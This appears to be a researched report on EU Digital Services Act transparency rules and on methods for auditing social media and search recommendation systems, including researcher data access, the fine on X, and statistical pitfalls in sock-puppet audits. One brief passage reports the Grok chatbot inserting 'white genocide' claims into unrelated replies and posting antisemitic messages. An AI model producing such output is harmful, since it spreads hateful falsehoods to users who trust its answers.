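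The duty is also vague. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues observe in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) that the law does not define "plain and intelligible language" or "most significant", so platforms and the firms that audit them develop their own interpretations. A regulator could make "most significant" measurable by asking a platform to switch off one criterion at a time and report how much the feed changes. If switching off predicted replies removes 9 of the feed's top 20 posts, and switching off the age of the post removes only 2, then predicted replies matter more, even if the platform's terms list age first.

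Some platforms also attach an explanation to individual posts, often headed "Why am I seeing this?". In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested TikTok's version with automated accounts, comparing each explanation with the account's known behaviour and the video's metadata. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of its recommended videos, although the account had never commented on anything. TikTok also always included generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, which may be true but which users can't act on.

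The mismatch may have arisen because the ranking relied on a mistaken profile of the account, or because separate software wrote the notices without access to the real reasons. TikTok may also have changed its notices since then, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings about the platform reproduce poorly and soon go out of date. The 34 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a platform can give false explanations on a large scale, but not of the current error rate. It also gives auditors reason for caution because, as Solarova and colleagues point out, using a platform's explanations to judge whether the platform complies is circular reasoning.

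Even a true notice explains only a post the user has seen. The resident cannot ask why the lead-pipe story is missing, because the screen shows nothing to click. Eslami and colleagues' FeedVis tool showed Facebook users the posts left out of their feeds. A platform could similarly list, say, the 50 posts from followed accounts that came closest to appearing.

Privacy law may give some users a stronger right to an explanation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) set out the joint view of Europe's data protection authorities. They do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is an automated "decision" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, notably if it can have serious consequences. A person who faces such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic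 behind it. In a February 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied to that person's data. One missing news story would rarely be serious enough to qualify, but a feed that keeps showing weight-loss videos to someone with an eating disorder might be.

### Advertisements and removed posts

Article 39 requires very large services to keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show. Each entry must include the advertisement itself, on whose behalf it ran, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. If the water company buys advertisements before the town votes on replacing its pipes, a reporter can look up who paid for them and who they were aimed at.

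Companies have often fallen short of this. eucrim, a European law journal, reports that X's repository did not clearly show what an advertisement contained or who had paid for it. TikTok promised in December 2025 to show each advertisement in full, including the web addresses behind its links, and to update its repository faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Steve Peers, a professor of EU law, recounts that Amazon went to court to avoid publishing information about its advertisers and won a delay, which the Court of Justice overturned. Repositories also differ in structure, so it is slow to follow one advertiser across several services. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national regulators meet, has welcomed a Commission commitment to draft guidelines on this.

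An advertisement repository doesn't show how a feed ranks ordinary posts. The DSA Transparency Database comes slightly closer to showing this, because it collects the reasons platforms give users for removing or restricting their posts. Anyone can search or download these reasons almost in real time. A journalist could use the database to notice that a platform had suddenly started removing far more posts about public health.

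Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that on 2 December 2026 officials and companies were still discussing data quality, the use of category labels and inconsistent reporting. If one platform files false claims about tap water under health and another files them under consumer information, the first will seem to have a problem with false health claims that the second lacks.

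The database also covers only restrictions on posts that a platform considers illegal or against its rules. A post can therefore lose most of its audience without appearing in the database. If the lead-pipe story ranks low because the software predicts few replies, that doesn't count as a restriction, so the platform files no entry.

### Published ranking code

X has published much of the code that ranks its feed, along with the weights it gives to replies and other reactions. Programmers can search code like this for explicit rules, such as a bonus for one politician's posts, and notice when the company changes them.

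Published code is much weaker evidence of how a given post will rank. Suppose the trained model estimates a 4 percent chance that one resident will reply to the lead-pipe story and a 0.4 percent chance that another will. At the weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026, replies add 0.20 points to the story's score in the first feed and 0.02 in the second. The code and the weight are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's training and the data about each resident. Readers of the code therefore can't tell whether the model underestimates interest in local news. If a company also withholds the weights, they can't even tell whether a reply counts for more than a like.

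Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. The Commission could check, because the DSA lets it order access to a very large service's databases and algorithms. It could run the same posts through the published and working versions and compare the rankings. A company could also offer the public a test page where the live system scores invented posts for invented users. This would show how the model behaves without exposing anyone's data.

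### Citations and chatbot instructions

Citations are the main disclosure in generative search, but they cover only the sources that the answer used. A service could also disclose the search queries it sent and the passages it retrieved. The resident could then discover that the software had found the newspaper's story but the model had left it out. Most people would never open such a list, but journalists and publishers would have good reason to. British proposals for Google would provide some of this disclosure. According to Davies and Cohen, the proposals include better attribution of sources in AI Overviews and more transparency about "grounding", the step that supplies retrieved material to the model.

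Some companies also publish their chatbots' system prompts, the standing instructions that they place before every user's question. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Published prompts could reveal an instruction to prefer certain newspapers or avoid certain subjects.

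Published system prompts are a poor guide to what causes a particular answer. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI then deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and anyone could see the deletion in the public file. But xAI later blamed a different change, to code that ran before the request reached the chatbot. Training also affects answers far more broadly than a page of instructions does. It can lead a model to favour official sources, such as a water company, even if no instruction mentions them.

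The law requires less disclosure from chatbots than from feeds. Article 27 refers to online platforms, and it is unclear how far it applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission has classed as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI, which is bringing advertisements to ChatGPT across Europe, will have to publish an advertisement repository.

### Two routes to data for researchers

Researchers used to depend on whatever data companies chose to offer. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) points out that governments are demanding new protections for teenagers online, and that without data nobody independent can establish whether these work. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media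 data* (Gardener, 2026), a British taskforce report with Boutopoulou as lead author found that researchers still face significant barriers.

Researchers' access to data from very large services used to depend on the services' goodwill. Article 40 of the DSA now places two legal duties on these services, one covering internal data and the other covering data that is already public.

| | Internal data: Article 40(4) | Public data: Article 40(12) |
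|---|---|---|
| Examples | Ranking records, click counts, results of internal tests | Posts, public comments, displayed view counts |
| Who can apply | Researchers at a research organisation | These, and researchers at other non-profit bodies |
| Who decides | The regulator where the company has its EU base | The company |
| Use so far | 49 applications by 19 May 2026, none approved by mid-September | In force since 2023; the Commission fined X over it in 2025 |

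The newspaper could not apply for internal data, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. A university team could apply if it framed the question as a risk to media pluralism rather than a dispute about one story.

1. The team checks whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, requires. If not, it decides what internal data to ask for. It might want to know, for every post by 200 local newspapers, how often the software gathered the post as a candidate, where it ranked and how many people saw it.
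2. The team applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. It must disclose its funding, show that it can keep the data secure, and explain why the access is necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk. It must also promise to publish its results free of charge.
3. If the team applies in its own country, the coordinator there makes an initial assessment and passes the file on. The coordinator where the company has its EU base takes the decision, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. For most large services, that is Coimisiún na Meán.
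4. If the coordinator approves, it grants the team the status of vetted researcher for this project and sends the company a formal request for the data.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

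Researchers could not use this route until the European Commission had settled the details in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation that took effect at the end of October 2025. The act sets a time limit for coordinators and requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, with suggested conditions of access. The Commission states in the act's preamble that these suggestions should not bind the coordinator. Otherwise, a company could block a request by insisting on conditions that no university could meet.

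Researchers first have to know what data to ask for. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the platforms' data catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Applicants have to guess what records a company keeps. This is harder for search engines, because outsiders understand their internal data less well than that of social networks. A team comparing four platforms must also file four applications.

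Most applications have made little progress. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Matheson, an Irish law firm, mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one. On 16 September, almost eleven months after the route opened, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any and were going through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. Some of this caution is reasonable, since the first approvals will guide later ones and companies may challenge them in court. But a feed can change several times in eleven months, so by the time researchers receive the data, the system they asked about may no longer exist.

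### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, filed one of the first requests within days of the route opening. As it explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. It fears that news sites will lose the visitors who pay for their reporting, which would put media pluralism at risk even if every overview were accurate.

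Google can see what happens after each search, whereas outsiders have to rely on panels of volunteers. But total click counts would not show whether overviews reduce clicks. Even if people clicked through to a website after 40 percent of searches without an overview and 20 percent of searches with one, overviews might not have caused the difference. They might appear mostly on simple factual questions, which would have led to fewer clicks anyway. A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of its service to randomly chosen users, would provide better evidence. If Google ever switched overviews off for a random group, the difference in clicks would measure their effect. Weller reports that researchers asked for data on such tests while the Commission was working out the access rules.

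The request also shows how little outsiders can infer from watching a service. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got overviews on German politics, including several that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. Weeks later, such overviews had become rarer. AlgorithmWatch and its allies had complained to the German regulator in the meantime, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was reacting to the complaint or had changed the system for another reason.

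AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German coordinator, but the Irish coordinator will decide because Google has its EU base in Ireland. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation. That is very unlikely, because Weller said twelve days later that coordinators had approved nobody. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied. AlgorithmWatch had also requested data about chatbots in February 2024, before the European elections that June, and then waited 20 months for the rules it needed.

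### The fine on X

Public data should be easier to get, because anyone can look at it one page at a time. Researchers need it in bulk, for example to count how often local news appears among a country's most-viewed posts. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the company they want to study, and that company makes the first decision on whether to give them access.

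The Commission concluded that X used that position to keep researchers out. On 5 December 2025, it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s corrected action under the DSA fixes on data access* lists four failures in researchers' access to public data. X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting public posts themselves. The fine also covered X's advertisement repository and its blue checkmarks, which users could buy without a meaningful identity check.

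The European Commission did not publish its reasons. It marked the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) as sensitive, and the public could read the text only after the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy. The committee called it a secret censorship decision, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). The contents do not support the charge of censorship, because none of the three breaches concerns which opinions X allows or how it ranks them. But by withholding the text, the Commission made the accusation easier and also withheld an explanation of what the duty to give researchers data means for every other platform. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes, for example, that platforms may not use prices to restrict research.

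In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X will process applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public pages (copy them automatically). It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the national regulators' board had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. It is too early to say whether the fine has improved access. The best evidence will be how many applications X accepts and how quickly.

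X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. This is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support it. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects mainly to the Commission treating Musk personally, and companies he owns that have nothing to do with X, as part of the "provider" responsible for the breaches. Because this objection concerns who should pay and how far EU law reaches, the court could accept it and annul the fine without ruling on what researchers are entitled to. The Commission has said that it will defend the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

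The Commission has also accused Meta and TikTok of obstructing researchers. In preliminary findings issued in October 2025, it said that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it burdensome to request public data and often left researchers with partial or unreliable material. These findings are not a ruling, and the companies can respond to them. TikTok settled a case about its advertisement repository on the day X was fined, but European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising* lists researcher access as a separate part of the proceedings.

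### Secrecy, privacy and manipulation

Companies object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. A rival with Google's ranking model would save years of work, and even click counts can reveal commercial strategy. Under Article 40, a company can raise this objection but doesn't decide the outcome. The coordinator can mediate, and researchers can work on the company's data in a secure environment and publish only their conclusions. The EU already overrides secrecy to promote competition. In July 2026, it specified how Google must share search data with competing search engines under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the purpose as helping rivals improve their services. If competitors can have search data, secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse it to university researchers.

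Privacy is a better objection to disclosure. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A Cambridge University researcher later collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Google also objected to the order to share search data, calling the order's privacy protections "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*.

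To limit these dangers, the vetting rules require security standards, data management plans and formal privacy assessments. Weller fairly observes that platforms which call researchers untrustworthy also sell data to paying customers, but this inconsistency doesn't make a leak less harmful. A coordinator can reduce the risk more effectively by approving the least revealing data that answers the research question. AlgorithmWatch needs only totals, which identify nobody, whereas the data for a study of how feeds treat individual users over time need far more protection.

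Disclosure also helps people who want to manipulate rankings, as Granka argued about search engines in 2010. If a platform announces that replies count heavily, some accounts will post insults to provoke replies. Platforms could therefore tell the public which criteria matter most and give exact spam filters only to regulators and vetted researchers. But secrecy prevents less manipulation than companies suggest, because marketing firms already work out many ranking rules by trial and error. Newspapers and residents' groups rarely have the money for that, so secrecy can leave them worse informed than the manipulators.

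### Lawsuits against researchers

Researchers who collect data without a platform's permission risk being sued. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram in which volunteers had shared their feeds through a browser extension. Facebook had told the group that the project broke its terms, and AlgorithmWatch feared a court case it could not afford. Facebook said it had never threatened to sue.

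In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform, alleging among other things that it had scraped posts. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, after the group had spent eight months defending itself. The judge found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. In December 2025, the US government included the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, in visa bans that also covered Thierry Breton. Under terms that X introduced in November 2024, anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes the company $15,000 per million, or $75,000 for five million.

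Platforms have legitimate reasons to restrict scraping, since spammers, data brokers and AI developers use the same methods as researchers. X's promise to the Commission separates researchers from these groups, but it protects only "eligible" researchers, and X decides who qualifies. If X wrongly rejected a university team and the team collected the posts anyway, X could still sue it for breach of contract. A regulator could prevent this by certifying eligibility itself, so that researchers would know before they start whether the company's terms apply to them.

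## Auditing a recommendation feed

Researchers who have data, or permission to collect it, still need a way to separate the feed's effect from everything else that shapes what people see. An algorithmic audit gives a system controlled inputs, such as accounts with known habits, and measures what the system shows in response. Solarova and colleagues contrast this with the yearly compliance audits that very large services pay for, which rely mainly on documents and interviews. Chapman (2025) reports in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that only some of the first paid auditors checked whether a user's settings changed the feed.

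### From a risk to a measurement

Nobody can measure a "risk to civic discourse" directly, so Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, recommend breaking it into scenarios. Each scenario names the people affected, the harm they suffer, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. Their example is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline fills with posts about self-harm. In the tap-water case, the scenario might be that residents who watch videos about drinking water get more and more videos calling water tests a fraud, and so ignore warnings about lead. The scenario has to name the part of the platform because a platform runs many recommenders, and its home feed may behave differently from its list of related videos.

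The auditor next needs an outcome that another person could count in the same way, such as the share of videos shown that call water tests a fraud. The auditor must decide what counts as "shown", how long each session lasts and how the test accounts behave. Solarova and colleagues warn that such small choices can change an audit's conclusion. Auditors should publish their plan before collecting any data, so that they can't later pick the version with the most striking result.

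The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know. Comparing a profiled feed with an unprofiled one shows what profiling adds. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts shows what changes when a user switches to the ranked feed, including the addition of posts from accounts they don't follow. To test for unequal treatment, an auditor can use Cen and Shah's comparison of two accounts that differ in a single trait, such as age.

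Suppose fraud videos make up 12 percent of the profiled feed and 8 percent of the unprofiled one. The auditor could report the gap as 4 percentage points or as 50 percent amplification, since 12 is one and a half times 8. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent is also 50 percent amplification, although it adds only one video in a thousand. A report that gives only the ratio can make a tiny change sound alarming.

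To label the videos, auditors usually write a rule, have people apply it to a sample, and let language models label the rest. Suppose the true shares of fraud videos in the two feeds are 12 and 8 percent, and the model catches 90 percent of the fraud videos and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The measured shares would be about 12.6 and 9.0 percent, shrinking the gap from 4 points to 3.5. Errors that differ between the feeds are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. For instance, a model that often misses the claim in videos without speech would undercount fraud videos more in the feed that has more videos of that kind. Labels can also shift if the developer updates the model during the audit, so the auditor should keep to one version or relabel everything at the end.

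### Counting accounts, not videos

The auditor still has to work out how far chance could explain the gap. Suppose the audit uses 40 accounts with profiling and 40 without, and each account sees 500 videos. The accounts in each group do not all get the same feed, and their shares of fraud videos vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the auditor repeated the test, is

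6 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 1.34 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error, about 2.6 points. The auditor can report a gap of 4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points.

A careless auditor might instead treat the 20,000 videos in each group as 20,000 independent observations. The standard error would then be

√(0.12 × 0.88/20,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/20,000) ≈ 0.003

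or 0.3 points, which gives a margin of about 0.6. This is far too small. The 500 videos in one account's feed resemble each other because the software chose them all for the same profile, so the 500th video adds little to what the first 499 revealed.

The correct margin of error is about 4.5 times the one calculated by treating the videos as independent. Squaring that ratio gives a "design effect" of about 20, so the 20,000 videos provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Showing each account ten times as many videos would barely reduce the margin, but using 160 accounts per group instead of 40 would halve it.

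In this example the auditor finds a gap with either method. If the measured gap were only 1 point, the careless method would put it between 0.4 and 1.6, and the auditor would report a gap. The correct method would put it between −1.6 and 3.6, a range that includes zero, so the auditor would not report one.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how treating repeated measurements as independent can make a difference look far more certain than it is. They tested the common accusation that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one political side. In April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated every hourly reading as independent, chance alone had a less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁶ probability of producing a gap in views per follower as large as the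 one they found between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts. When they compared accounts instead, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large 81 percent of the time.

They then assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real political effect could remain. The hourly method still produced a significant difference in 95 percent of these trials, while the account method did so in about 4 percent, close to the expected 5 percent.

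The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their political positions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. Pro-Israel videos typically entered the data 128 hours after posting, when they had already gathered views, while pro-Palestinian videos entered within an hour. These differences can make one side look suppressed even if TikTok treats both alike.

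However, the study does not show that TikTok treats both sides equally, because it included so few accounts that it could rule out only large differences in reach. Its results are consistent with accounts on one side having greater reach than those on the other in almost three-quarters of pairings, compared with half under equal treatment. View counts also depend on what audiences choose to watch, so even a clear gap would not have shown that the ranking caused it.

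### Four ways to collect the data

| Method | Best suited to showing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to one trait or habit | The accounts may not behave like people |
| Histories donated by users | What real people watched over months | There is no comparison feed, and skipped recommendations may be missing |
| Browser extensions | Real users' feeds beside a baseline at the same moment | Participants volunteer, and extensions rarely cover phone apps |
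| Experiments inside the company | What the ranking causes among real users | The company decides what to test and publish |

Automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, give an auditor the most control. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent example on TikTok. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

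Of 567 runs, 323 met the researchers' quality standard, and these collected about 284,000 recommended videos. Three language models voted on whether each video was political and which party it favoured. The models used English transcripts, which existed for only 26 percent of the recommendations, but the researchers found a similar party balance in a large sample of videos without transcripts.

In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers report that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

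The study compares mirror-image accounts, so unequal treatment could simply reflect a larger supply of popular Republican videos. To test this, the researchers built 48 models that recommended videos in proportion to measures such as likes, comments or followers. All of them predicted a smaller Republican tilt than TikTok produced, and most predicted a Democratic tilt, so popularity is a poor explanation. A difference in the training videos is harder to rule out. The Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok's software might have been responding to the style of the videos rather than to the party. The study also covers only an account's first week and cannot establish whether TikTok intended the result.

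### Accounts that behave like people

A test account that watches every video to the end, or scrolls at the same speed all day, may get a feed that no human user would get. Training can also fail to give an account's feed the intended slant. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts on partisan videos and found that watching alone was not enough for TikTok's recommendations to reflect the accounts' politics. They retrained the accounts and excluded those whose recommendations still showed no clear leaning. This check is sensible, but it limits the results to accounts whose politics were reflected in their recommendations.

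Language models can make audit accounts behave in more varied ways. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas with traits such as political type, age and education, and assigned 80 accounts to each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to process every post and select, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account spent half its sessions on X's ranked feed and half on the chronological one.

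The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and political posts than the chronological feed. It also showed more right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. Left-leaning posts were not significantly more common overall, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them. This agrees with what Gauthier and colleagues found among real users of X in 2023, so artificial behaviour is less likely to have produced the result.

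Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, so Morosini and colleagues could also change the information X had about a user without changing how the user behaved. They gave some accounts a different birth date, a name suggesting another gender, or an IP address in another place. On average, these changes made almost no difference. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, and their directions varied. This suggests that X responds to such traits, but roughly half of the significant effects could be flukes, so they are weak evidence about any particular group.

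Morosini and colleagues handled the clustering problem well. They averaged each account's feed first, then based the uncertainty of the comparison between feeds on the 14 personas rather than the 200,000 posts. The baseline is less convincing because the accounts chose whom to follow from a page of X's own suggestions, so X had already influenced the chronological feed. The instructions also pushed the accounts to act on at least one post in five, which is more than many people do.

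Video is harder to simulate because an agent that reads only text misses the pictures and sound that hold a viewer's attention. *PersonaAct* (2026) trains agents to respond to both, and reports that recommendations on three Chinese video platforms narrowed as the agents kept watching. The researchers checked the agents' realism on only two personas, too few to represent a platform's users.

### What users seek and what the system adds

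An audit that only follows recommendations cannot show whether they increase or decrease the share of far-right videos a person watches. Suppose an account simulating a user who likes far-right videos follows YouTube's recommendations, and 30 percent of what it watches is far-right. A real person with the same taste might have watched 50 percent without the recommendations.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed a test to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One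 bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed recommendations by a different fixed rule, choosing the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

Across 1,304 runs, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material on average than the bots that copied real people. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

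This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pulling such viewers further to the extreme when the researchers ran the test in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so the result is only weak evidence about earlier years, and nobody can now rerun the old system.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues go further and attribute the difference between the two kinds of bot to users' own preferences. This conclusion is less secure, because earlier YouTube recommendations may have helped form the habits the bots copied. The method measures only what the recommender adds from a given day onwards.

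### Real users' feeds

Donated histories record the behaviour of real users. In Europe, users can request their own records under privacy law and pass them to researchers, who can then follow months of ordinary viewing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* cites a study that combined such donations with test accounts and estimated that TikTok chose only 30 to 50 percent of videos based on a user's known interests. But donors' records do not show what the same people would have seen in another feed. Records that list only what people opened also omit the recommendations they ignored, which may be much of what the platform was promoting.

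A browser extension can capture a user's feed along with a baseline for comparison. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used one with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The extension copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, without knowing which feed it came from.

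Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants liked the ranked feed's posts very slightly more overall (0.06), but liked its political posts less (by 0.18). The result for political posts weakens the defense that a platform's ranking gives people what they want.

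Each person supplied both feeds, so differences between people could not distort the comparison. Milli and colleagues used a paired permutation test to check whether the difference between the feeds could be due to chance. A computer randomly swaps or keeps the labels "ranked" and "chronological" for each participant, recalculates the average difference across all participants, and repeats the process many times. If hardly any of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

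The labels depended on participants' judgment, and a partisan reader may see hostility where others see a joke. Milli and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 answer the same questions about the posts and got similar results. Their participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats, and the study captured each feed only at particular moments. The ranking had also influenced whom people followed, so it partly shaped the chronological baseline.

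The researchers also tried ranking the roughly 20 posts by whether each participant wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed posts from the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An auditor who measured only total hostility would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of opposing views.

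### Experiments inside the company

A company can randomly assign millions of real users to different feeds and record everything they see. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, which examined a group of users whom Twitter had kept on the chronological feed. Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but the study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician. So even with random assignment, an auditor has to state whether a finding applies to whole parties or individual politicians.

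These experiments can understate a ranking's full effect, even with better data. If a ranking promotes angry posts, people will write more of them, and those posts will also reach the users with chronological feeds, which narrows the gap between the groups. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had the same limitation.

### Changes during and after the test

A feed can change during an audit because the company updates its software or because the news changes. If an auditor tests the profiled accounts in March and the unprofiled ones in April, news of a contaminated reservoir in between could account for the whole difference between their results. Running both groups at the same time largely solves this, because an event that affects everyone then appears in both. Simultaneous testing does not help if an update affects only the profiled feed, so the auditor should also report the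 results day by day.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that audit results soon go out of date. It repeated earlier tests in January and February 2025, about three years after the originals, and found that watching a video for longer had replaced following an account as the strongest influence on the feed. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had an average similarity of only 10 percent, down from 35 percent in the original study. An auditor who compares one test account with one control could easily mistake such ordinary variation for the effect of the trait being tested.

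That study has the same weakness, because most of its comparisons used only one or two pairs of accounts. When the researchers requested TikTok's records of their bots, they also found that the records included the videos watched but, for most accounts, not the likes and follows, perhaps because the bots used the website rather than the app. Watching may therefore have seemed more important than following partly because TikTok ignored the follows. Few audits check such records, and without them the team could have reported the change with too much confidence.

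The results also depended on how the team measured similarity. When it compared the hashtags on videos shown in different countries, it found almost no similarity between most of the feeds with a strict measure, but around 65 percent with a looser one that counted any single matching tag or part of a tag.

Few results carry over from one country to another. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that audits concentrate on a few platforms, Western countries (especially the United States) and English-language content. A European regulator investigating local news in Portugal could use the American election studies to design a test, but would have to collect its own evidence.

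### Tests that the company can recognise

Platforms have good reason to detect automated accounts, since propagandists and spammers use them as well as auditors. TikTok strengthened its detection after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' data collection a week after the election. In the 2025 repeat study, TikTok banned five bots during the test and 15 afterwards. Detection can also distort results without stopping the test, because a platform might give a suspected bot a more limited feed than it gives a person.

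A company might also improve its feed while researchers are watching, as Bagchi and colleagues warned. It could give replies less weight in its ranking for a month, or show more news and less abuse to accounts it has linked to an auditor. None of these studies found a platform doing this, but most could not have detected it.

Repeated tests make such behaviour harder, because a company that wants good results every month has to keep the improvement in place. They also show roughly when a feed changed, which an auditor can compare with the dates of software updates, elections or official warnings. The main obstacle is the labour required. Repeating the TikTok tests took about nine person-months, partly because the original researchers had published incomplete code or none that still worked. A regulator could reduce this work by paying for a small permanent set of test accounts and requiring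 auditors to publish their code.

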